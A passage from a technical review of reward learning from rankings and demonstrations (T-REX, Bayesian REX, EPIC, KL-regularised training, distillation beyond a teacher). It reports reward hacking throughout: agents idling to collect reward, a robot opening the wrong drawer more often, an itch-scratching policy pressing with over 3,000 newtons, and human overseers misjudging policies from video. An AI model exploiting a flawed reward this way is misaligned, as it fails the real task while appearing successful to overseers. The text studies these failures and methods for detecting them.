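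Reward learning still failed on the Itch Scratching task after Tien and colleagues removed the distractors, enlarged the network and added data. A scratch counts only if the robot touches the right spot, moves the contact point by more than a minimum distance, and keeps the force below a limit, all at the same time. The network learned weights that stayed nearly constant over the whole attempt, including positive weights on the commands to two of the arm's joints, so the robot swung the end of its arm in circles near the itch. Performance rose sharply once the researchers gave the network a signal for whether a scratch had occurred, but writing a program to detect success is already a good part of the work of specifying the reward.

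### Wrong labels and missing information

The main experiments used perfect labels, which real rankings won't have. Tien and colleagues simulated four kinds of imperfect user. One preferred the better attempt with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry model, one gave more weight to recent events, one skipped pairs in which both attempts were poor, and one answered wrongly at random 10% of the time. Policy performance dropped sharply while test accuracy stayed high. For the Bradley-Terry user and the one who skipped poor pairs, test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels.

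In one comparison, one user mislabelled less than 3% of pairs, far below the 15% that T-REX tolerated in Hopper. Another user skipped poor pairs, which did damage even without labelling mistakes, probably because the network then learns little about which failures are worse than others, and a policy in training fails much of the time. Noise and distractors together did more harm than either alone.

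The reward network may also lack information that people use to judge an attempt. In a separate Feeding experiment, the policy succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward network could observe everything that affected the true reward. Without information about the food, success fell to 4.0%. The robot still brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way, since the network could not tell a full spoon from an empty one. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without seeing the food, so only the reward network needed that information. The T-REX experiments created a similar gap in Seaquest by covering the oxygen meter.

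### How optimisation finds the errors

These failures have different causes but usually develop in the same way. The learned return of a policy is its true return plus an error:

$$\hat J(\pi) = J(\pi) + E(\pi).$$

RL searches for the policy with the highest learned return, so it selects for both high true returns and upward errors. The selected policy's return can be overestimated even if the errors average zero. Suppose 1,000 policies are equally good, and the errors in their learned returns are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest learned return will then exceed that policy's true return by about 3.2 on average. With only ten policies, the average overestimate would be about 1.5. A more thorough search makes the overestimate larger even though the reward function is the same.

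The learned reward also tends to have larger errors for behaviour unlike the training data. If half the options are familiar and have small errors, while the other half are unfamiliar and have errors five times as large, the option with the highest learned reward will almost certainly be unfamiliar. The policy therefore spends more time in unfamiliar states where the learned reward is too high and avoids those where it is too low.

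Tien and colleagues measured this movement by training a classifier to distinguish the states and actions in the reward's training data from those of the finished policy. They used its predictions to estimate how far apart the two distributions were. In Feeding, hiding the food raised this estimate from 4.7 to 45.7. In Itch Scratching, removing the distractors lowered it from 18.7 to 8.6. But the measure doesn't always follow performance. In Reacher, with the largest dataset, noisy labels led to slightly less distribution shift than perfect labels. A policy that improves on its demonstrations also has to behave differently from them, so the size of the shift alone can't show whether the policy has found a better strategy or an error in the reward.

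They also measured the distance between the learned and true rewards, both on the training data and on the states that policies visited during RL. In Feeding, the reward fitted to noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one fitted to perfect labels on the training data (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it during RL (0.164 against 0.130). Larger networks also fit the true reward more closely on the training data and less closely during RL. Hiding the food produced a large error even on the training data (0.684 compared with 0.165), so distribution shift doesn't explain all of that failure.

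Labelling the policy's new behaviour helped in Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments, and it should help when unfamiliar states are the only difficulty. But McKinney, Duan and colleagues found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that rewards learned alongside one agent can fail when reused to train a new one from scratch. The original agent may have avoided some of the reward's errors only because it never encountered them during training.

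Tien and colleagues had less success with repeated labelling. In a preliminary test, they collected ten attempts from the latest policy, labelled them against each other and the old data, updated the reward and the policy, and repeated this 50 times. The reward's test error stayed very low, but the policy still performed poorly. A penalty for departing from the training data didn't solve the problem either. Fresh labels may work only if there are enough of them to outweigh the old data, or if the network can represent what is wrong with the new behaviour.

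### Exploits the original policy already performs

A policy can exploit a learned reward by repeating a mistake it already makes more often. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, starting from a policy trained by supervised learning. That policy succeeded in 17% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14%. They then trained it with RL on scores from Robometer, the reward model trained on comparisons and progress labels. Successes rose by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. When they instead trained the same starting policy on the simulator's own measure of completion, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

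Successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common because both scored well above average. On a scale from 0 to 1, Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, compared with 0.32 across all attempts. Most attempts made little progress and scored very low. Rating the wrong drawer above these other failures was enough for RL to make that mistake more common.

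A simple calculation reproduces the pattern. Suppose optimisation multiplies the share of each outcome by $e^{k\bar r}$, where $\bar r$ is that outcome's average score and $k$ is the strength of optimisation, and then rescales the shares to total 100%. The overall average score implies that the remaining failures averaged about 0.18. With $k = 2$, successes rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. The measured shares after training were about 27% and 25%. Luo and colleagues use a more exact version that takes the whole distribution of scores into account.

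They tested the explanation by making predictions before training. In a second task, the robot had to place a red cube on a block while ignoring another cube. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so choosing one position more often meant choosing the other less often. Robometer scored the wrong cube's position higher in one of three arrangements, and in that arrangement RL raised the rate of wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69%. In the other two, the rate fell from 18% to zero.

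The effect could also be removed in the drawer task. After each attempt, a program returned the other drawers to their starting positions in the simulator and used Robometer to score the altered pictures, so the robot could no longer gain reward by opening the wrong drawer. Wrong-drawer failures then rose by only 1.9 points, and successes rose by 14.1. This repair needs no human labels, but it needs a simulator and a list of the objects that the robot should leave alone.

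The problem carried over to a physical robot arm. The policy opened the wrong drawer in 8% of trials before RL, 24% after training in simulation on Robometer's scores, and 10% after training on the simulator's measure of completion. Training on Robometer's scores also raised the success rate from 11% to 18%, so someone who monitored only that rate would have concluded that training was working.

These results suggest that unfamiliar states do not fully explain how policies exploit the learned reward. The starting policy had opened the wrong drawer many times, so anyone watching its attempts could have seen the mistake. Collecting more varied data would not be enough if the reward model still scored this mistake highly.

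### How failed imitation differs

A cloned policy can also sit idle, but for a different reason. A Breakout clone that never releases a new ball looks much like the D-REX agents waiting at the start screen, but a few random actions are enough to get it moving again. Random actions would not fix an agent that earns rewards by waiting, because further training would teach it to wait again.

A cloned policy may act dangerously when its accumulated errors take it into unfamiliar states, though the cloning objective doesn't train it to seek those states out. If the wheeled robot's clone drifts towards the staircase, it may fall on some runs and not others. But if a learned reward is too high near the stairs, RL will train the robot to drive there as reliably as possible.

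Distractors can mislead both cloned policies and agents trained on learned rewards. Tien and colleagues cite earlier work in which giving a cloned policy more information made it perform worse because it relied on the wrong cues. A cloned policy that relies on an irrelevant cue acts wrongly when the cue happens to appear, whereas an agent trained on a reward that values the cue will try to produce it, as the Reacher arm did by spinning.

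More demonstrations generally bring a clone closer to the person it copies, flaws included, while more RL on a misidentified reward makes the agent better at the wrong task. People might still accept that risk because, in the drawer experiment, the policy trained on Robometer's scores opened the right drawer more often than the supervised policy did, although it also opened the wrong one more often.

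## Testing the learned reward before relying on it

Someone who has only a ranking can't compare a learned reward with the true one, but they can still test the learned reward before a robot acts on it. The quickest check, counting the pairs of demonstrations that the reward orders correctly, takes seconds. Training a policy and watching what it does takes much longer but can detect far more problems. Some of the checks in between need the true reward, so they are useful mainly to researchers.

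### The order of attempts

The weakest check is to hold back some ranked pairs and count how many the learned reward puts in the right order. This catches a network that has memorised its training pairs. The rewards that Tien and colleagues fitted ordered 93% to 98% of held-out pairs correctly and still led to failed policies.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) relies on a similar measure, the agreement between the learned and true rewards' rankings of a set of trajectories, because training policies would be impractical in its environments. The paper argues that agreement over a large and diverse set is strong evidence because it covers all the trajectories, not only the highest-ranked ones. But RL optimises for the highest-ranked behaviour. Suppose a reward orders 999 attempts perfectly but ranks a thousandth, truly the worst, above them all. Only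 999 of the 499,500 pairs are wrong, so the accuracy is 99.8%, yet RL would teach the policy to imitate the worst attempt.

A plot of predicted against true return is more informative because it can include attempts better than any demonstration. Brown and colleagues drew such plots for T-REX's simulated robots. If the points keep rising beyond the best demonstration, the reward extrapolates to those better attempts. However, that part of the plot requires the attempts' true returns. A user with just a ranking can check the order only up to the best demonstration, a range that training has already fitted.

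Even a complete plot can make a learned reward look worse or better for training a policy than it is. In Q\*bert, T-REX's predictions extrapolated poorly, but its policy far outscored the best demonstration. One of S3RR's HalfCheetah rewards correlated closely with the true return, but its policy did worse than the average demonstration. The plotted attempts usually come from other agents, so they may include nothing like the behaviour that RL on the learned reward will produce.

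### What the reward responds to

An attention map, or saliency map, shows which parts of the input affect the learned reward. For a game, a program can cover small patches of the screen one at a time and record how much the predicted reward changes. For a robot with named inputs, it can calculate how the predicted reward would change if each input rose slightly. Neither calculation requires the true reward, but someone has to know which inputs should matter to judge the map.

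Tien and colleagues used maps of named inputs to find what went wrong in their experiments. In Feeding, the map showed that moving the spoon in one direction raised the reward throughout the attempt, even past the mouth. In Reacher, it showed that the reward increased only slightly with joint speed. They also had to map how widely each input varied to see why this slight effect mattered.

They made these maps from recordings of policies already trained on the faulty rewards. Someone who mapped the Reacher reward before training would have seen a small weight on speed and could easily have dismissed it. Maps of a game screen that record only the size of each change can show that the reward depends on the ball, but not whether it favours hitting or missing it.

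### Distance from the true reward

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which measures the distance between two rewards without training a policy. EPIC ignores differences that don't affect which policy is best, such as scale and *potential shaping*. Potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ can be any bounded function of the state. For example, shaping can reward the wheeled robot for approaching the dock and penalise it for moving away.

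EPIC first removes any shaping by converting each reward to a standard form. Let $m(s)$ be the average reward for taking a random action in state $s$ and arriving in a random next state, and let $\bar m$ be the average of $m$ over random states. The standard form is

$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - m(s) + \gamma\left(m(s') - \bar m\right).$$

EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two converted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution, and turns it into a distance:

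$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.707 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. If a reward depends only on the current state, as T-REX's does, the standard form reduces to $\gamma\left(R(s') - \bar m\right)$, so the EPIC distance between two such rewards depends only on their correlation over states.

Gleave and colleagues proved that the return lost by optimising $R_B$ instead of $R_A$ is at most

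$$\frac{16K\,\|R_A\|_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B).$$

The constant $K$ is large if the coverage distribution rarely includes transitions that the two optimal policies make often. The bound is loose even in good conditions. With $K = 1$, $\|R_A\|_2 = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, a distance of 0.1 allows a loss of 160. If every reward is between −1 and 1, all returns lie between −100 and 100, so the loss is at most 200 even without the bound.

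The result also depends heavily on the coverage distribution, and nobody knows before training which states the policy will visit. For the larger of two reward networks that Tien and colleagues compared, the distance from the true reward was 0.210 on the training data but 0.707 on the states that policies visited during RL. These distances correspond to correlations with the true reward of about 0.91 and about zero.

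EPIC has other weaknesses. It combines states at random, so some of the transitions it tests are physically impossible in the task. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that learned rewards can be inaccurate on these transitions because the training data contain none of them. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes that paper's alternative, DARD, as more predictive because it accounts for the dynamics. *STARC* proves that no measure built like EPIC is "sound", which means that a small distance doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to the range of possible returns. The distance can be small because two rewards share a large component that averages out for every policy, even if they differ in the small component that determines which policy is best.

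EPIC's main limitation is that it requires comparing the learned reward with the true one, which Gleave and colleagues acknowledge is "rarely possible outside of benchmarks". They suggest that users without a true reward could train several rewards by different methods and put more trust in any large group of them that agree. Such agreement is weak evidence if the rewards are learned from the same demonstrations. For example, if the larger cube is always red in those demonstrations, every method may learn to prefer red.

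### Watching the trained policy

Without the true reward, the most direct check is to train a policy on the learned reward and watch what it does. RL searches for behaviour that the learned reward scores too highly, so the trained policy may reveal errors that no recorded attempt would. Watching would have exposed the agent waiting at the start screen, the spinning Reacher arm and the spoon behind the person's head.

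A bad policy doesn't prove that the learned reward is bad, because RL may have failed to optimise it. Tien and colleagues separated the two cases by comparing learned returns, and a user without the true reward can do the same by comparing the policy with the demonstrations. If the policy looks worse than the demonstrations but has a higher learned return, the reward is wrong. If its learned return is lower, RL has failed, because the demonstrations show that behaviour with a higher learned return exists.

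A good policy doesn't prove that the learned reward is good. Gleave and colleagues give an example with three outcomes, where the user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks C above B. A still ranks highest, so the agent goes to A and its policy looks correct. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst outcome.

People can also misjudge what they see. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which language models write reward functions as code. Two of its authors watched videos of the trained agents and rated how fully they had completed their tasks. Their ratings correlated with the benchmark's scores at 0.78 for a robot arm handling objects, but at only 0.36 for robots assisting a patient and 0.26 for humanoid robots. One policy scored well at scratching a simulated patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's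 arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. A video doesn't show force, so a user would have to think to measure it.

### Sampling many rewards instead of one

T-REX keeps one best-fitting reward, although many others may fit the ranking almost as well. Bayesian REX, which Brown and colleagues introduced in 2020, samples many of these rewards and scores a policy under each. If the scores vary widely, the ranking contains too little evidence to evaluate the policy.

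The method starts by training a network that summarises each state as 64 numbers, $\phi(s)$, using the ranking and additional tasks such as predicting the next state. It then freezes the network and considers only rewards of the form $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where the weight vector $w$ has length 1. Let $\Phi_\tau$ be the sum of the features along trajectory $\tau$. Using the same formula as T-REX's ranking loss, the probability of the observed ranking under weights $w$ is

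$$P(\text{ranking} \mid w) = \prod_{\tau_i \prec \tau_j} \frac{e^{w\cdot\Phi_{\tau_j}}}{e^{w\cdot\Phi_{\tau_i}} + e^{w\cdot\Phi_{\tau_j}}}.$$

Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each set of weights, given the ranking:

$$P(w \mid \text{ranking}) \propto P(\text{ranking} \mid w)\,P(w).$$

Here $P(w)$ is a prior that excludes weights that give the worst demonstration a negative return. The researchers added this restriction to help RL, but it may also favour reward functions that give the agent reward for staying alive.

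A program draws samples from this distribution by Markov chain Monte Carlo. It starts with random weights, then repeatedly makes a small random change and compares the old and new probabilities. If the new weights are more probable, it moves to them. If they are half as probable, it moves to them half the time and otherwise keeps the old weights. Over many steps, the program visits each region of possible weights in proportion to its probability. It needs to calculate the feature totals $\Phi_\tau$ only once, so 100,000 steps took only about five minutes on a laptop.

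To evaluate a policy, Brown and colleagues run it 100 times and average its feature totals to get $\Phi_\pi$. Its predicted return under each sampled reward is then $w \cdot \Phi_\pi$. They sort these returns and take the 5th percentile as a lower bound:

$$b(\pi) = \text{5th percentile of } \left\{w_1\cdot\Phi_\pi,\; w_2\cdot\Phi_\pi,\; \dots,\; w_N\cdot\Phi_\pi\right\}.$$

If the method's assumptions hold, the policy's true return is at least $b(\pi)$ with 95% probability. The bound is useful for comparing policies, but it isn't in game points because the length of $w$ is arbitrary. Using the bound is a milder form of the pessimism that Zhu and colleagues proposed, which uses the least favourable plausible reward.

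Brown and colleagues say that the bound is safe only if the features are good, the sampling has covered the plausible weights, and the preferences are accurate. If all 64 features omit something important, every sampled reward omits it too, so the rewards may agree and still be wrong.

### An idle policy in Beam Rider

Brown and colleagues tested the bound on Beam Rider with four policies, A to D, saved at successive stages of training on the true reward. They also included a policy that does nothing and survives until the emulator times out.

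| Policy | True score | Steps | Mean predicted return | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 480.6 | 1,373 | 17.1 | 7.9 |
| B | 703.4 | 1,413 | 22.7 | 11.9 |
| C | 1,828.5 | 2,390 | 45.5 | 24.9 |
| D | 2,586.7 | 2,965 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Idle | 0.0 | 99,994 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |

The idle policy has the highest mean predicted return of the five policies but by far the lowest 5th percentile. Ranking by the 5th percentile puts the other four in the correct order.

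The idle policy has a higher total than policy D because it runs 34 times as long. Its average reward per step under the sampled rewards is only about 0.001, compared with 0.019 for policy D. An idle step is also slightly good under some sampled rewards and slightly bad under others. At the 5th percentile it is worth about −0.016, which adds up to −1,557 over almost 100,000 steps. The length of the run therefore increases both the idle policy's apparent value and the uncertainty about it.

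The bound also gave sensible results for human play. One player pretended to play Beam Rider, moving and shooting while trying not to hit any enemies. The bound was 2.4 for this attempt, 4.5 for a genuine but poor one and 5.8 for a good one.

### Where the bound misleads

In Breakout, a useless policy had a higher 5th percentile than an excellent one. The table includes a policy trained with PPO on the most probable sampled reward, and an idle policy that never releases the ball. The last two columns give the results after Brown and colleagues ranked one trajectory from each of these two policies and repeated the sampling.

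| Policy | True score | Mean | 5th percentile | New mean | New 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| D | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| Trained on most probable reward | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
| Idle | 0.0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

A cautious user relying on the original bound would have preferred the idle policy, which scored nothing, to the policy that scored 401. The idle policy also had a higher bound than policy A, which hit some bricks.

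No demonstration had reached the top layers of bricks, and the sampled rewards gave widely different scores to a policy that did, as they had to idling in Beam Rider. A wide spread in scores shows that a policy has gone beyond what the demonstrations cover, but not whether it has found a better way to play or a way to exploit the reward. A method meant to outperform its demonstrators has to go beyond the demonstrations, so rejecting every policy with a wide spread would discard some of the method's best results.

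The bound can also be overconfident. In Seaquest, the idle policy had a 5th percentile of 842.5, compared with about 25 for the best of the partly trained policies. Nearly all the sampled rewards favoured idling, so their agreement did not protect against this error.

The bound can also mislead when a policy has been optimised against the learned reward. In another Beam Rider test, Brown and colleagues compared the first 2,000 steps of three policies, so length could not explain the differences. A policy that dodged between the enemies' firing lanes scored 2 points and had the lowest bound. But the policy trained on a reward from Bayesian REX scored 649 and had a bound of 38.1, while the policy trained on the true reward scored 2,135 and had a bound of only 19.5. The policy trained on the learned reward had an advantage because RL had selected it for behaviour that such rewards rate highly.

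Changes to the method can reverse its conclusions. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) tested an earlier version on the same kind of Breakout data, and that version ranked the policies correctly. The idle policy had a 5th percentile of −134.9, while a policy that scored about 420 had 75.7. The earlier version learned its features from the ranking alone and scaled the weights differently. Its idle runs also lasted 99,994 steps instead of 7,000, which would magnify any disagreement about idling. Without the game score, a user would have no obvious way to know which version to believe.

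Other ways of estimating uncertainty were no more reliable. Brown and colleagues also tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the network to produce varied predictions. In Breakout, the 5th percentile of these predictions was 3,912 for the idle policy and 74 for the policy that scored 401. An ensemble of five T-REX networks correctly rated idling as bad in Breakout, but it also ranked policy D below policy A.

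### Asking people for more rankings

In Breakout, the two extra ranked trajectories corrected the order of the two policies. The high-scoring policy's bound rose from −370.2 to 289.1, and the idle policy's fell from 1.0 to −13.5. In Seaquest, ranking a single idle trajectory of 3,000 steps lowered the idle policy's bound from 842.5 to −578.2.

These are large corrections for very little work, but the test was easy because it re-evaluated the same policies that had supplied the new trajectories. The researchers didn't report training a new policy on the corrected Breakout reward, and such a policy might have found a different exploit.

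Uncertainty about a policy's predicted return can help identify which trajectories a person should rank, even when it can't determine the correct ranking. In Breakout, the gap between the mean and the 5th percentile was 468 for the high-scoring policy and 40 for the idle one, but less than 8 for policy D. In Seaquest, it was 1,629 for the idle policy and about 30 for the best partly trained policies. Someone who ranked a trajectory from each policy with a wide gap would have found all three mistakes, including the two where the 5th percentile was too high.

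Tien and colleagues labelled every new pair in the 50-round trial where repeated labelling failed, whether or not the reward's prediction for that pair was uncertain, so the trial doesn't test targeted queries.

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tested learned rewards on six small grid tasks they built, in which an irrelevant cue usually accompanies success. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples as the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the recorded attempts go straight to the goal, still water predicts success. The network may then learn to reward still water, which the agent could produce by stopping anywhere.

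Their method, IMPEC, keeps a sorted list $T$ of the attempts ranked so far. It estimates how much the position $\psi$ of a new attempt $\xi$ would reduce uncertainty about the network's weights $\theta$:

$$I(\theta;\psi \mid T,\xi) = H(\theta \mid T,\xi) - H(\theta \mid \psi,T,\xi),$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty. It selects the attempt with the largest expected reduction and finds its place by repeatedly comparing it with attempts on the list. If the list has 31 entries, five comparisons are enough to place a new attempt, and its position then determines its order relative to all 31. However, a wrong answer to the first comparison would put it in the wrong half of the list. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be sensitive to such errors.

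With the same number of comparisons, IMPEC led to a higher average return than ordinary preference learning in all six tasks. In crossing a row of lava, for example, the averages were 17.7 and 8.7. This was mainly because fewer of IMPEC's runs learned the irrelevant cue. The evidence is modest, with five runs per task, and the method made little difference in two tasks. IMPEC also chooses only among existing recordings, so it can't collect comparisons on an exploit that first appears during RL.

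### Asking for targeted demonstrations

A learner can also request new demonstrations. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for features that people may have neglected while demonstrating. Suppose someone guides a robot arm carrying coffee across a table. If the cup stays upright in every demonstration but its distance from a laptop varies widely, the person may not care how close the cup gets to the laptop, or may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright.

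The program calculates the variance $\sigma_i^2$ of each feature across the demonstrations. Simulations tell it what variance to expect when a demonstrator attends to the feature ($o_i = 1$) and when they don't ($o_i = 0$). It then finds the most probable set $U$ of neglected features:

$$P(U \mid \sigma^2) \propto P(U)\prod_i P(\sigma_i^2 \mid o_i).$$

A language model first removes features that probably don't matter for the task. The robot then says which features it is still uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, and requests demonstrations that address them. When fitting the reward, the program uses the new demonstrations mainly for those features and the original ones for the rest.

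In simulation, the targeted requests recovered the reward better than requests about random features. Merker and colleagues then tested the explanations with 12 people and a physical robot arm. Demonstrations given after an explanation improved the result by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range of true reward. Demonstrations without guidance lowered it by 0.018, and those given after people watched the robot's attempt lowered it by 0.016.

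Most of this gain depended on how the program used the demonstrations. Without the special weighting, demonstrations given after an explanation also made the result worse, by 0.017. When the weighting was applied in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. The explanations always named the correct feature, which a deployed robot couldn't guarantee. They didn't significantly reduce participants' workload, and equal numbers of participants preferred the explanation and watching the robot's attempt. But those who watched often misidentified which feature needed attention, so people who inspect a policy may notice that something is wrong without knowing what to correct.

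This way of finding gaps assumes that consistent behaviour is deliberate. If a driver always brakes late, the program would have no reason to ask about braking, because it varies so little. It also wouldn't ask about falls downstairs if the person never drove near the staircase, because the number of falls would always be zero.

### Supervision between training runs

T-REX and Bayesian REX need no human judgments while RL is running, which Brown and colleagues present as an advantage over methods that query people throughout. But the Breakout and Seaquest corrections required someone to obtain a suspicious trajectory, place it in the ranking and fit the rewards again. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping a person involved in this way. After refitting the rewards, a user would also have to train a new policy and inspect it.

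This can still take much less labour than continuous labelling. Ranking a few extra trajectories takes minutes, while Ibarz and colleagues used 6,800 labels per game. But nobody knows in advance how many rounds a task will need. In the Atari experiments, each round would also require another 50 million frames of RL, during which the policy could learn to exploit the reward before anyone checked its behaviour.

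## Keeping the policy close to demonstrated behaviour

A designer can limit the effect of a reward's errors during training by restricting how far the policy departs from what the demonstrator did. T-REX and D-REX have no such restriction. But every improvement on the demonstrator is also a departure. The demonstrations include neither the wanted crossing without knocks nor the unwanted driving along the top of the staircase, so a strict limit can prevent both and a loose one can allow both.

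### Copying a person or seeking their approval

Paul Christiano describes the appeal of copying in *Against mimicry*, on Arbital. A "copycat" predicts what its user would do and does that, so it "never does anything you wouldn't do". This rules out most catastrophes in a way that is easy to understand. If the user is bad at the task, the copycat can imitate a person who has help from another AI system. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate people could cause human extinction, and explain why they think these arguments fail.

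Christiano nevertheless thinks the copycat has a serious flaw, because a machine often can't do exactly what a person does. Suppose a person stacks some blocks in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks the pile over the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over just as the person does. By many natural measures of similarity, the robot imitates the person best by knocking the pile over every time. The person would want it to stack the blocks slowly, even though they never do so themselves.

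Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes Christiano's other way of basing an agent's behaviour on a person. The agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer could approve of slow stacking without having done it. Christiano also expects mistakes to do less damage than a wrong goal would. If the overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent should behave carelessly too, and someone would probably notice. An agent with a wrong goal might work against its users and hide the problem.

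The overseer's judgment limits such an agent. In chess, it would play the moves the overseer thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win. It might also find actions the overseer rates highly by mistake. Christiano suggests avoiding this by having the agent also seek approval for the steps of its reasoning, including any search for such mistakes. But an agent that learns from examples what people approve of still relies on a learned proxy, and Christiano would not want to use that version where the stakes are high.

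Christiano considers approval more suitable for weak systems, which are unlikely to fool the overseer, and imitation more suitable for systems powerful enough to imitate people successfully. A real system may be able to fool people before it can imitate them. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* therefore proposes a game much like GAIL, except that the demonstrator adapts to the learner. The person always completes the task but tries to look like the machine, while the machine is trained to look like the person and a classifier is trained to tell them apart. For example, the person would learn to stack blocks slowly so that the machine could copy the person. However, the machine learns only behaviour that both can produce and that the classifier can't tell apart. If the person can only walk and the machine can only crawl, the machine learns neither. Christiano would need a further procedure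 to take the machine beyond this shared ability.

### A penalty for unlikely behaviour

The most common compromise between imitation and optimisation lets RL maximise the learned reward but charges the policy for departing from a *reference policy*, often a clone of the demonstrator. The charge depends on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each possible behaviour $y$:

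$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The divergence is zero if the policies are identical, and it is large if the trained policy often does things that the reference policy rarely does. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\hat r(y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of departing.

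At the best policy, moving a little probability from one behaviour to another can't raise this total. That is true only if $\hat r(y) - \beta\log\left(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\right)$ is the same for every behaviour, which gives

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

The best policy is the reference policy with each behaviour's probability multiplied by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ and rescaled by the constant $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to 1.

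Suppose the wheeled robot's cloned policy usually reaches the dock after some collisions, sometimes reaches it without any, and occasionally circles beside it without entering. The learned reward mistakenly scores circling highest.

| Behaviour | Learned reward | True reward | Reference policy | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docks after knocks | 0 | 0 | 90% | 73.9% | 2.5% |
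| Docks cleanly | 1 | 1 | 9% | 20.1% | 13.8% |
| Circles beside the dock | 2 | −1 | 1% | 6.1% | 83.7% |

The average true reward is 0.08 for the clone, rises to 0.14 at $\beta = 1$ and falls to −0.70 at $\beta = 0.25$. Some optimisation helps because clean crossings are initially more common than circling, but the frequency of circling grows faster. The average learned reward rises throughout, so a user who saw only the learned reward would choose the worst of the three policies.

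The penalty also has the block-stacking problem. Failing every time has a divergence of $\log(1/0.05) \approx 3.0$ from the person's behaviour, while stacking slowly has an infinite divergence because the person never does it. A cloned network rarely gives any action a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the penalty is finite, but it can still be large for a useful change. If the driver's clone brakes early only 5% of the time, braking early on ten separate approaches adds about $10\log 20 \approx 30$ to the penalty. The penalty therefore discourages correcting a person's habits, whether or not those habits are good.

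### Extrapolating from a teacher

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, used this objective to train language models that outperform the model they learn from. In their starting point, *on-policy distillation*, a student model writes its own answers, and training moves the student's probabilities for each piece of text towards the teacher's. They show that this is the same as maximising a reward implied by the teacher,

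$$\hat r(y) = \log\frac{\pi_T(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)},$$

with a KL penalty and $\beta = 1$. Here $\pi_T$ is the teacher, and the reference policy is usually the student before training. The reward is positive for text that the teacher finds more probable than the untrained student does.

They then multiply the reward by a scale $\lambda$, which is equivalent to setting $\beta = 1/\lambda$. Apart from the rescaling constant, the best student is

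$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_T(y)\left(\frac{\pi_T(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\lambda-1}.$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the second factor disappears and the student imitates the teacher. Above 1, the student moves past the teacher, continuing in the direction from the reference policy to the teacher. If the untrained student chooses the better of two steps 40% of the time and the teacher 60%, the trained student chooses it 64.8% of the time at $\lambda = 1.25$ and 69.2% at $\lambda = 1.5$. The method also amplifies any bad habits the teacher has acquired. Like SPIN and DITTO, it assumes that one policy is better than another without having anyone compare their outputs.

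Yang and colleagues made two teachers by training copies of a four-billion-parameter model with RL, one on mathematics and one on programming. They then used each teacher separately to train the original model. The table gives average accuracy on four competition mathematics tests and three programming tests.

| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.4% | 52.4% |
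| Teacher | 46.0% | 61.2% |
| Student, scale 1 | 46.5% | 60.8% |
| Student, scale 1.25 | 48.0% | 62.1% |

A scale of 1 roughly reproduced the teacher, and 1.25 surpassed it in both subjects. Another 100 steps of RL raised the mathematics teacher's accuracy only to 46.9%, while the student reached 48.0% after 50 steps of distillation, so the student's lead was not simply due to the teacher stopping training too soon. But a scale of 1.5 could make training unstable and worsen the results. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student then exploits the implied reward by favouring text with an excessively large ratio of probabilities. Answers also grew longer as the scale rose.

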